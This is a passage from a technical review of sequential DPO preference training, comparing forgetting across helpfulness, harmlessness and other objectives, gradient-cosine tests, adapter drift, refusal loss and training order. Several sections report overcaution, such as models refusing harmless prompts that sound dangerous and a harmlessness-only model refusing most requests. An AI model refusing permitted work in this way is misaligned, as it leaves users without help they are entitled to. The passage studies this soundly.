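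Backward transfer compares an objective's final score only with its score right after its own training stage. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring the drop from the best earlier score instead. If accuracy on the first task is 0.7 after its own stage, then 0.8, 0.6 and finally 0.5 after later stages, their measure gives a loss of 0.3, while backward transfer gives a loss of 0.2.

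*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) points out that any method that holds back learning on the current task can score well on backward transfer and still end with low accuracy. For example, a model that stayed at 50% on every task would have a backward transfer of zero. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also measure intransigence, which is how much worse a model does on its newest task than a model given mixed training on all the data so far.

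Backward transfer is undefined for mixed training, because there is no earlier stage to compare with. Any direct comparison with sequential training has to use final scores on every objective.

### Fixed responses and generated responses

Margins and accuracies score fixed responses, which people or other models have usually written in advance. This is cheap, gives the same result every time and needs no judge. But users see the responses that the model generates itself, and there are several ways to score those:

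- **Win rate:** the judge is often another language model and may favour long answers, so some benchmarks correct for length. In the results that Meng and colleagues list for the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, this correction raises Claude 3 Opus from 29.1% to 40.5%.
- **Safety classifier:** a model labels responses to dangerous prompts as safe or unsafe, or as refusals or compliance.
- **Over-refusal test:** the prompts are harmless but may sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and the score is the share that the model refuses. Without such a test, a model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe.

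LifeAlign fills its score matrix from generated responses, using word overlap with reference answers and a language model as judge.

Results on fixed responses do not reliably predict results on generated ones. Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate during DPO training and found that both rose at first. As the weights moved further from the reference policy, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs cases in which the model with the better DPO loss has the worse win rate. A second stage can move the model even further from $\pi_0$, so good scores on old pairs may become a poorer guide to the quality of its answers.

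### Rising margins with less likely chosen responses

The margin of a pair can also rise while the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose training moves the log-probability of the chosen response in the earlier example from −20 to −24 and that of the rejected one from −18 to −30. The margin is then 0.3 × (−4 + 12) = 2.4 and the loss is only 0.09, but the chosen response is 55 times less likely than before. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both log-probabilities falling in this way on HH-RLHF.

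The gradient explains why. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights. In a small DPO step on one pair, the changes are proportional to

$$\text{chosen: } \|s_w\|^2 - \langle s_w, s_l\rangle \qquad\qquad \text{gap: } \|s_w - s_l\|^2$$

The gap cannot shrink, because a squared length is never negative. The chosen response becomes less likely whenever the overlap $\langle s_w, s_l\rangle$ exceeds $\|s_w\|^2$, which can happen when the two responses are similar and lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers that of the chosen one. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) derives a general version of the first expression.

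In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the preferred response's probability during training, and they examine where the lost probability goes. They trained models on single prompts with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but harmless variants such as "yes" took its place. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of the opposite answer, "Yes", rose sharply.

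The same thing happened with safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt and marked refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. As the DPO loss fell, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses, as measured by the model's internal representations, prevented the drop.

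These results limit what we can conclude about retention from a reward margin. If a second training stage made both responses to an old prompt a thousand times less likely, the reward margin and relative accuracy would not change, but the model might answer that prompt quite differently. Bhandari and colleagues scored only fixed responses, so their findings of retention and improvement apply to how models rank those responses, not to what the models write.

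Tracking the log-probability of the chosen responses to old prompts would reveal such a shift, and Hugging Face's trainer logs it for any evaluation data the developer supplies. But a harmless change, such as from "Yes" to "yes", could also cause a fall. To tell whether a model still refuses dangerous requests after a later stage, a developer has to generate answers and check them.

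## How much a second stage erodes the first, and why

A second stage of DPO can remove most of what the first stage taught, leave it nearly intact, or reinforce it. The broadest evidence comes from Bhandari and colleagues, who took two objectives from each of the four datasets, trained on them in both orders, and scored every model on both objectives after each stage. In their results, the outcome depended heavily on which objectives were paired. Their tests of the cause are much less conclusive, but their published scores suggest a fairly simple explanation for most of the losses.

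### Eight two-stage runs

Every run starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Training updates a LoRA adapter with about 84 million weights, spread over seven weight matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. Each stage makes one pass over its dataset, and the second stage continues training the adapter from the first. A stage lasts about 281 optimiser steps on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, 58 to 69 on HelpSteer2, and 875 on UltraFeedback, where the batch size is 8 pairs instead of 32. Each order has one run, and all runs use the same random seed.

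The table shows the scores on the first objective before and after the second stage, always measured against the original model.

| Dataset | Order of training | Average margin on first objective | Relative accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1 → 55.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0 → 61.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1 → 80.1 |
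| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0 → 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3 → 57.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6 → 95.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, then honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1 → 87.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction-following | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4 → 84.1 |

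Forgetting is clearest on HH-RLHF. Harmlessness training cut the helpfulness margin by 68.8%, and helpfulness training cut the harmlessness margin by 23.6%. Both objectives stayed above the original model's level. About a third of the gain in relative accuracy survived for helpfulness, and about two-thirds survived for harmlessness.

Both HelpSteer2 runs lost part of their margin, 0.273 for verbosity and 0.205 for coherence. The percentage losses, 6.7% for verbosity and 22.2% for coherence, are misleading because verbosity started with a margin more than four times as large.

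On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness held steady through later helpfulness training. When the order was reversed, margin and accuracy gave conflicting results, as described in the previous section. On UltraFeedback, both objectives improved regardless of order.

### Which pairs gain and lose

These averages hide a lot of variation between individual pairs. Even in the run with the worst forgetting, the length-normalised margin rose for 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs, and in UltraFeedback it fell for about a fifth of pairs. The next table shows the average loss in each quartile of first-stage margin, where Q4 has the highest margins and negative numbers are gains.

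| First objective, then second | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.000 | +0.044 | +0.030 | +0.093 |
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | +0.025 | +0.024 | −0.005 | +0.009 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, coherence | +0.011 | −0.005 | −0.016 | −0.083 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, verbosity | −0.035 | −0.007 | +0.007 | +0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | −0.017 | 0.000 | −0.015 | −0.064 |
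| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | −0.032 | −0.055 | −0.084 | −0.151 |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following, honesty | −0.106 | −0.104 | −0.240 | −0.805 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instruction-following | −0.019 | −0.048 | −0.234 | −1.027 |

The pairs with the highest margins changed most in six of the eight runs, but not always in the same direction. They gained the most in both UltraFeedback runs but lost the most when harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, so a high margin does not guarantee that a preference will last through a second stage.

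Some of this pattern may come from the sorting. Pairs that the first stage happened to push up more than others end up in Q4 and are likely to fall back later, even if the second stage is unrelated to the first objective. The coherence row fits this explanation, with small gains at the bottom and small losses at the top. The UltraFeedback rows don't, because Q4 gained. But a second stage that increased every positive margin by the same percentage would also produce the largest gains in Q4, so these rows don't show that training disproportionately raised high margins.

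### The second dataset has similar side effects on the original model

Bhandari and colleagues also scored each first-stage model on the objective it had not yet trained on. These models had no earlier DPO stage to forget. On HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness alone lowered relative accuracy on helpfulness to 38.1%, so the model did worse than the original on about 62% of the helpfulness pairs. Training on helpfulness alone lowered relative accuracy on harmlessness to 41.1%.

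These scores make it possible to test the prediction that rewards add up when each stage resets the reference policy. If they do, the final margin on the first objective should equal the margin from the first stage plus whatever the second dataset does to that objective when it is used alone on the original model. The published figures contain everything needed for the sum:

| First objective, then second | First stage | Side effect of second dataset alone | Sum | Actual final margin |
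|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.731 | −0.508 | 0.223 | 0.228 |
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.925 | −0.362 | 0.563 | 0.707 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, coherence | 4.048 | −0.363 | 3.685 | 3.776 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, verbosity | 0.925 | −0.005 | 0.920 | 0.720 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.622 | +0.761 | 1.383 | 1.230 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | 14.071 | +1.318 | 15.389 | 16.930 |
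| UltraFeedback: instruction-following, honesty | 8.195 | +6.152 | 14.347 | 15.114 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instruction-following | 5.331 | +7.471 | 12.802 | 13.114 |

The sum correctly predicts the direction of the change in all eight runs, and every actual margin is within 26% of the predicted one. The error that matters most in practice is for coherence, where the sum predicted almost no change after verbosity training but the margin fell by about a fifth.

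On this evidence, most of the "forgetting" is a side effect that the second dataset would have had on any similar model, and the first stage's preferences don't seem especially fragile. A developer could therefore estimate the damage in advance by training on the new dataset alone and scoring the result on the old objective. But the estimate would cover only the average margin, and it rests on one seed.

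Bhandari and colleagues attribute the stability of harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF to the strength of the harmlessness signal. But helpfulness training alone raised relative accuracy on harmlessness to 73.5%, probably because the responses marked as more helpful were mostly benign. The second stage was therefore reinforcing the first objective, so we can't tell from this run whether a strong preference would survive a stage that worked against it.

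The study has no mixed-training run for comparison. If harmlessness training makes a model less helpful regardless of the order of the data, some of the 68.8% loss might also occur in a model trained on a shuffled pool.

### Labels, prompts and signal strength

Directly contradictory labels can't explain the HH-RLHF losses, because the two halves have no flipped pairs and share only 0.86% of their prompts. Bhandari and colleagues list no exact label conflicts in the other three settings either, although the two rankings in the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset sometimes disagree.

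The two halves of HH-RLHF can still teach opposite habits. In an extreme case from *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on balancing objectives with reinforcement learning, a model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts and had the highest harmlessness score and the lowest helpfulness score in the comparison. The relative accuracies of 38.1% and 41.1% on HH-RLHF suggest a similar but milder conflict.

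Different prompts are a second possible cause. Bhandari and colleagues describe HH-RLHF as a "distributional" conflict because its halves come from different kinds of conversation. But the second stage can erode the first even when the prompts are shared. Each of the other datasets draws both objectives from one collection of prompts, and on HelpSteer2 this erosion occurred in both orders. It is unclear whether separate prompts alone can cause it, because the two halves of HH-RLHF also reward different behaviour. Repeating the harmlessness stage with randomly assigned labels would help distinguish the effect of the prompts from that of the preference, since it would keep the prompts and responses but remove the preference.

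The UltraFeedback gains arose because the two objectives, instruction-following and honesty, are almost the same in practice. Training on instruction-following alone gave 84.3% relative accuracy on honesty, higher than the 82.4% from training on honesty itself. The second stage was therefore close to a second pass over the same preferences, and the margins roughly doubled, as the ideal formula predicts for a repeated dataset.

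*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) measures the conflict between two objectives before training for either. Two reward models, one for each objective, score responses from a model trained for neither, and the measure is how often they rank a pair of responses in the same order, with 50% expected by chance. For one pair of objectives that barely conflicted, even training a separate model for each weighting of the two produced only slightly different results.

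Unequal signal strength can also cause losses even when the two preferences do not conflict on average. Verbosity training alone had a neutral effect on coherence overall, with an average coherence margin of −0.005 and relative accuracy of 51.2%. Yet as a second stage, the same training cut coherence accuracy from 66.0% to 57.0%. Results on PKU-SafeRLHF were similar. Harmlessness training alone left relative accuracy on helpfulness at 51.4%, but as a second stage it cut that accuracy by 9.9 points.

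A likely reason is that a strong second stage moves individual margins a long way in both directions. In an invented example, helpfulness margins after the first stage follow a bell curve with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.4, so 67% of them are positive. If the second stage then adds an unrelated random amount to each margin, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5, the average stays at 0.6 but only 55% are positive, because the changes are typically much larger than the original margins.

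The source of the chosen responses may also matter. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two sources for safety training. Human-written refusals were improbable under the model, and training on them with DPO inflated the refusal rate and caused severe forgetting. When the model was trained on refusals it had written itself, after being instructed to refuse, it learned to decline unsafe requests without these side effects. The report gives no figures for this comparison, but it suggests that two datasets with the same objective can do very different amounts of damage.

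### The gradient test

To look for a cause inside the model, Bhandari and colleagues tested whether the second stage pushes the weights in a direction that directly harms the first objective. At intervals during the second stage, they took the gradient of the current DPO loss, $g_2$, and computed another gradient, $g_1$, on a fixed batch of pairs from the first objective. They then calculated the cosine of the angle between the two:

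$$\cos(g_1,g_2)=\frac{\langle g_1,g_2\rangle}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}$$

A value of +1 means that the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. At 0 the gradients are orthogonal, so a very small step on one objective has no effect on the other.

Each run had five to eight measurements, covering only the adapter's weights. The average cosines ranged from −0.007 to +0.028:

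| Dataset | Order of training | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | −0.007 |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | −0.004 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 0.000 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | −0.002 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | +0.028 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | −0.003 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, then honesty | +0.004 |
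| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction-following | −0.001 |

Bhandari and colleagues find little evidence that direct opposition is the main cause. They think indirect causes fit better, such as drift in the weights, unequal signals or the absence of the old data, though they call the evidence suggestive rather than causal.

I would not put much weight on it even as a suggestion.

In the UltraFeedback runs, training on either objective raised the margin on the other by about as much as its own, so a working test should have found strongly aligned gradients. Instead it gave +0.004 and −0.001, both close to zero. A test that misses such a large overlap could also miss the conflict in HH-RLHF.

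### How a real conflict can produce a cosine near zero

Two random directions in a space with this many dimensions are usually nearly orthogonal, so we can't conclude much from an angle close to 90° alone. The cosine between them is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, which gives 0.0001 for 84 million weights. A cosine of −0.007 is about 64 times larger in magnitude, but real gradients are concentrated in far fewer directions than random ones, so the true chance level is higher. Without error bars, we can't tell whether the small negative values in HH-RLHF are more than noise.

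Noise makes the cosines smaller still. A gradient from a small batch is the sum of the average gradient for the whole dataset, $G$, and noise from the particular pairs in the batch. The noise in two separate batches is mostly unrelated, so it adds little to the numerator of the cosine, but it lengthens both gradients in the denominator:

$$\cos(g_1,g_2)\;\approx\;\cos(G_1,G_2)\times\frac{\|G_1\|}{\|g_1\|}\times\frac{\|G_2\|}{\|g_2\|}$$

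If the average gradient accounts for a tenth of the length of each measured gradient, a true cosine of −0.7 is measured as −0.007. The current gradient was computed from at most 32 pairs, or 8 in UltraFeedback, and the paper does not give the size of the fixed batch.

Small effects also accumulate. In the HH-RLHF run with the larger loss, the helpfulness margin fell by 0.503 over about 281 steps, or 0.0018 per step. A change that small is hard to detect in a single step, but consistent changes add up in proportion to the number of steps, while random noise grows only with the square root of that number. After 281 steps, the ratio of consistent change to noise is therefore about 17 times what it was after one step.

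Weight changes over complete runs support this. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran DPO separately on the helpfulness and harmlessness labels of PKU-SafeRLHF. For each objective, they subtracted the weights of a model trained on reversed labels from those of a model trained on the correct ones, which gave a direction in weight space. The cosine between the two directions was 0.396 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.34 to 0.38 for two other models. Repeating the training with different seeds gave nearly identical directions. The methods differ too much to compare these figures exactly with Bhandari and colleagues' cosines of −0.003 and +0.028 on the same dataset, but objectives can have related effects on the weights even when gradients from single batches look unrelated.

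A single cosine for the whole adapter can also hide conflicts in parts of it, because opposition in some layers can cancel agreement in others. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave a conflict score to each attention head, one of the small units through which a model relates words to one another. The score combined how far the gradients for refusing harmful requests and for general ability pointed apart with how much each ability suffered when they switched the head off. They then ran supervised safety training on one quarter of the heads at a time.

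| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General ability (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| Training the quarter with the highest conflict scores | 56.0 | 91.8 |
| Training the quarter with the lowest conflict scores | 61.3 | 92.6 |

Safety improved about equally, but general ability fell twice as much for the high-conflict heads. The gradient angle alone did not reliably predict the damage, even for individual heads. The experiment used supervised training with general ability as the other objective, so the result may not carry over to two DPO stages.

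*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) proposes a DPO-style method that corrects the combined gradient when objectives conflict. If gradient cosines from small batches are mostly noise, such a method may have little real conflict to correct at any given step, even when the objectives do conflict over a full run.

### Adapter movement

Bhandari and colleagues also compared the vector of all the adapter's weights after the first stage, $S_1$, with the same vector after the second, $S_2$. The size of the change, $\|S_2-S_1\|$, was 4.5% to 16.1% of $\|S_1\|$, and the cosine between $S_1$ and $S_2-S_1$ was always within 0.007 of zero. They interpret this as the second stage moving the weights roughly perpendicular to $S_1$ instead of reversing the first stage.

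However, $S_1$ probably consists almost entirely of random starting values. By default, the first matrix in each LoRA pair starts with random entries and the second with zeros, as in the original code by Hu and colleagues, so the adapter has no effect at first. In PyTorch, the usual random entries lie evenly between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, as a forum thread titled *Somthing about in nn moudles* explains. The average square of such an entry is $1/(3n)$. A first matrix with 32 rows of $n$ entries therefore contributes $32/3$ to the squared norm, and the adapter has 7 × 32 = 224 of these matrices:

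$$\|S_0\| = \sqrt{224 \times \tfrac{32}{3}} \approx 48.9$$

This is the norm of an untrained adapter, and the reported first-stage norms are between 48.77 and 49.44. If the runs used the default starting values, the percentages compare the second stage's change with random numbers rather than with the first stage's change. The cosine has the same problem, since almost any update is nearly orthogonal to a random vector of this size. It would be more useful to compare the second stage's change, $S_2-S_1$, with the first stage's, $S_1-S_0$.

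Comparing the products of the matrix pairs would be better still, because doubling one matrix and halving the other changes the list of weights without changing the model. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

How far the adapter moved did not determine how much the model forgot. The adapter moved furthest in UltraFeedback, where nothing was lost. It moved the same distance in HH-RLHF as in PKU-SafeRLHF, but the results were very different. Distance mainly followed the length of training, rising from about 5% after 58 to 69 steps to 9% after 281 and 16% after 875. It grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps, as in a random walk. If drift causes forgetting, its direction must matter more than its size.

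### Refusals lost to helpfulness training

Bhandari and colleagues generated no responses, so the stable harmlessness score in PKU-SafeRLHF doesn't show whether the model still refused dangerous requests. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, measured refusals directly. They first trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on 100,000 supervised examples, some of which taught it to refuse harmful requests. They then ran DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, in which the preferences are based on general answer quality and don't target safety.

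Before DPO, the model refused an average of 89.5% of harmful requests across three benchmarks. DPO on UltraFeedback cut this by 32.2 percentage points. The drop ranged from 11.7 points on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions, to 51.9 points on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. These figures are averages over three seeds, and a separate classifier matched the keyword-based refusal labels on 97% to 99% of responses. When Lu and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback with about 20,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, the drop was 9.1 points, after about a third as many training steps.

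In a check on one seed, the weights in each layer changed by only about 0.17% on average. Another version of the model, trained on safety-related text at the end of pretraining, changed by the same amount but lost 24.0 points instead of 32.2, so here too the size of the weight change did not determine the amount of forgetting.

This kind of loss can occur without conflicting preferences about safety. Lu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to teach the model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and its refusal rate fell by 16.9 points. That fits the idea that behaviour drifts when training no longer includes examples of it. But rewarding only correct answers may also teach a model to answer everything, which would conflict with its habit of refusing, much like the conflict in HH-RLHF.

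The 32-point loss is probably not typical of finished models. The main experiment used an early version of OLMo-2 trained on only 49 billion tokens. When Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with a version trained on about 4 trillion, the model still refused 99.7% of AdvBench prompts and 84.7% of unsafe XSTest prompts after DPO. Its XSTest loss was therefore at most about 15 points, compared with 52 for the early version.

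## Whether the order of the stages matters

A developer who trains on safety data and helpfulness data in separate stages has to decide which comes first, and there are plausible arguments for both orders. In the ideal case, both orders produce the same model if the reference policy is reset before each stage. In real training, the effect of order has varied between experiments. Reversing the stages changed one chat model's rate of harmless responses by 18.5 percentage points, while in a study of tool-using agents the final scores were similar either way.

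### The case for each order

The argument for training safety last assumes that the final stage has the most influence, because no later stage can undo its effects. A harmful answer is usually worse than an unhelpful one, so safety should come last. Lu and colleagues' model lost refusals during DPO on general preference data, which fits this view. They also found that safety-related text in pretraining made a model's refusals more durable only if it came at the very end, just before instruction tuning.

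The argument for training safety first assumes that safety training persists through later helpfulness training. It also assumes that safety training makes a model refuse harmless requests, and that a later helpfulness stage can correct this. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) describes a harmlessness-first approach, in which developers treat harmlessness as the foundation and then make the model as helpful as they can. This is mainly a claim about priorities, and it doesn't establish that training in that order works.

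The worry about over-refusal has better support. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked refusals during safety fine-tuning and found that the probability of refusing normal prompts reached about 10% in the early and middle phases. Toxic prompts resemble one another, so a refusal learned on some of them spreads to the rest, but it can also spread to harmless prompts that the model processes similarly. Whether a later helpfulness stage reverses this probably depends on whether its data includes enough harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A dataset of recipes and coding questions may contain few of them.

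### Small order effects on fixed responses

Bhandari and colleagues trained on each objective first in one run and last in another, which makes their runs a direct test of whether the last stage dominates. The table shows relative accuracy at the end of both stages.

| Dataset | Objective | Trained first (%) | Trained last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 61.4 | 59.7 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 55.4 | 57.8 |
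| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 57.4 | 58.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 80.1 | 83.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 57.0 | 59.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 84.1 | 86.0 |

Six of the eight scores were higher when the objective was trained last, but never by more than 3.8 points, and sampling error could account for most of the gaps. The other two were the harmlessness scores on the two safety datasets, which were slightly higher when harmlessness was trained first. Since helpfulness scored slightly higher when trained last, putting harmlessness first was marginally better for both objectives. The differences are too small to recommend that order, but they count against the idea that the last stage always dominates.

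### A large order effect in a chat model

Order mattered much more in the experiments in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The paper mainly argues that safety and helpfulness limit each other because most training prompts call for only one of them. Its method, MORA, rewrites prompts so that a single message contains both a harmful request and an innocent one, and the model has to refuse the first and answer the second. An appendix reports how order affected MORA and plain DPO.

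The runs started from Llama-3-SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model, and trained LoRA adapters for three passes over each dataset. The plain DPO runs used about 10,000 examples from each of PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback, with responses sampled from a model. The harmless rate is the share of responses to AdvBench's harmful instructions that a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labels safe. For the helpful win rate, a language model instructed to ignore any harm judges answers to ordinary requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark.

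| Training | Harmless rate (%) | Helpful win rate (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.73 | 50.00 | 48.37 |
| DPO, harmlessness only | 90.38 | 35.90 | 63.14 |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 38.46 | 77.23 | 57.85 |
| DPO, harmlessness then helpfulness | 56.53 | 72.29 | 64.41 |
| DPO, helpfulness then harmlessness | 75.07 | 62.36 | 68.72 |
| MORA, harmlessness then helpfulness | 99.26 | 73.23 | 86.25 |
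| MORA, helpfulness then harmlessness | 99.79 | 64.38 | 82.09 |

With plain DPO, each objective scored higher when it was trained last, harmlessness by 18.5 points and helpfulness by 9.9. Training harmlessness last gives the higher average, but that average weights a point of harmless rate and a point of win rate equally. If helpfulness had more than about 65% of the weight, training helpfulness last would score higher.

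The single-objective runs show that the safety training was unusually fragile. Helpfulness training lowered the harmless rate of the starting model by 8 points, but that of the safety-trained model by 34. Harmlessness training lowered the win rate by about the same amount whether it came first (14 points) or second (15 points). The loss of helpfulness therefore looks like a side effect that the safety data has on any similar model, as in most of Bhandari and colleagues' runs, while the loss of safety is much larger than such a side effect would explain.

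MORA's harmless rate is close to 100% in either order, but its win rate is 8.9 points lower when helpfulness comes first, almost as large a drop as with plain DPO. Huang and colleagues' description of MORA as robust to training order therefore fits its harmless rate but not its win rate. MORA has the better average when helpfulness comes last, whereas plain DPO has the better average when it comes first. The helpfulness stage undoes little of MORA's safety training, so putting it last lowers the harmless rate by only half a point.

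The plain DPO results lack independent confirmation. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), whose first author also worked on MORA, had already reported the same two averages for plain DPO, 64.41 and 68.72, and MORA appears to have reused those runs. OrthAlign's own method, which restricts later updates to directions that matter little for the first objective, shows a similar trade-off. It scored 88.07% on harmlessness and 71.12% on helpfulness when trained on harmlessness first, compared with 92.69% and 61.87% when trained on helpfulness first.

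### Safety training that persists in tool-using agents

The strongest evidence for training safety first comes from agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which another language model simulates the tools. Most requests are legitimate but carry some risk. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. An agent that guesses a number and updates the record is helpful but unsafe, while a safer agent asks for the dose first.

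To build the preference data, Plaut ran 27 models on every task and had two language models score each attempt from 0 to 3, separately for safety and helpfulness. The original helpfulness instructions partly rewarded safety, so Plaut removed all references to safety from them. Each preference pair contains two attempts at the same task that differ by at least 2 points on the relevant score. Each evaluator's scores produced one safety dataset and one helpfulness dataset, each with 10,000 to 13,000 pairs.

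Plaut trained four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA adapters, resetting the reference policy at each stage. There were five training conditions:

- safety only
- helpfulness only
- safety, then helpfulness
- helpfulness, then safety
- one run on a combined score, the average of safety and helpfulness

Each condition used two values of $\beta$ and three random splits of the tasks into 72 for training and 72 for testing. The evaluator that scored the training data never scored the resulting model, which reduced the risk of rewarding one evaluator's quirks. Averaging the published scores over the four models and both evaluators gives the following results for the main runs:

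| Training | Safety, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness, β = 0.05 | Safety, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting models) | 1.35 | 2.22 | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 | 1.46 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 | 2.18 | 1.69 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 | 2.05 | 1.83 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 | 2.12 | 1.70 |
| Combined score | 2.13 | 1.67 | 1.97 | 1.71 |

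Plaut measures how much of the safety training survives by comparing the safety-then-helpfulness model with two extremes:

$$\text{safety persistence} = \frac{\text{safety after both stages} - \text{safety after helpfulness only}}{\text{safety after safety only} - \text{safety after helpfulness only}}$$

A value of 1 means the helpfulness stage did not reduce safety, and 0 means the model ended up no safer than one trained only on helpfulness. The average was 0.84 for both values of $\beta$, with individual models between 0.64 and 1.05. Larger adapters gave similar averages, 0.80 and 0.92. When safety training came second, the equivalent figure for helpfulness was only 0.11 for $\beta = 0.05$ and 0.04 for $\beta = 0.1$, and neither is clearly different from zero.

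Plaut points out that the pull towards the reference policy can't explain this persistence. The first stage had the same kind of constraint and still changed the models far more than the second did.

A weak helpfulness stage is a more serious alternative explanation. Plaut is sceptical of it but does not rule it out. The table gives it some support, since helpfulness training alone left average helpfulness almost unchanged, at 2.21 against 2.22 for the starting models. When helpfulness training followed safety training, it had more to regain but recovered only about a fifth to a quarter of the gap. The near-zero figure for helpfulness persistence should also be interpreted cautiously, because the first stage had added no helpfulness on average, so the safety stage mostly removed helpfulness that the models already had.

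The way Plaut selected pairs may partly explain this. According to the paper, an agent that notices missing information and offers the user clear options typically scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. The scale stops at 3, so no attempt can beat it by 2 points on helpfulness. This cautious behaviour can never be the rejected response in the helpfulness data, and may often be the chosen one. This fits Plaut's hypothesis that safe behaviour in this setting is already close to a local optimum for helpfulness.

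### The combined score

The combined-score run was an attempt to teach both goals at once. Unlike mixed training on a shuffled pool, it gave each pair one label based on the average of its two scores. The models became much safer but less helpful, as in the sequential runs. Across all the trained models, changes in safety and helpfulness were strongly negatively correlated ($R^2 = 0.77$), and the combined-score models fell on the same line as the others. Yet some models in the training data, such as GPT-5.1, scored well on both.

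Plaut suggests that one reason is a shortage of data. The combined datasets had only 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, and training for three passes instead of one could only partly make up for this.

The required gap of 2 points also removed some of the most useful comparisons. A total refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, for an average of 1.5. No other attempt can average 2 points more or less than that, so such refusals cannot appear in the combined data. The same is true of a reckless attempt that scores 0 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. A model could still learn from the pairs to prefer good attempts to failed ones, but no pair compared a good attempt with either extreme. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether training on both goals together can work with better pairs.

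### Safety tuning before other tasks

*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an older study from Meta, supports the opposite order. Ung and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on safety tasks and question-answering tasks in both orders. The model forgot more of its safety training when safety came first than it forgot of its question-answering training when question answering came first. It also forgot more safety information about some groups of people than others. Ung and colleagues call this biased forgetting, and an average safety score would not reveal it.

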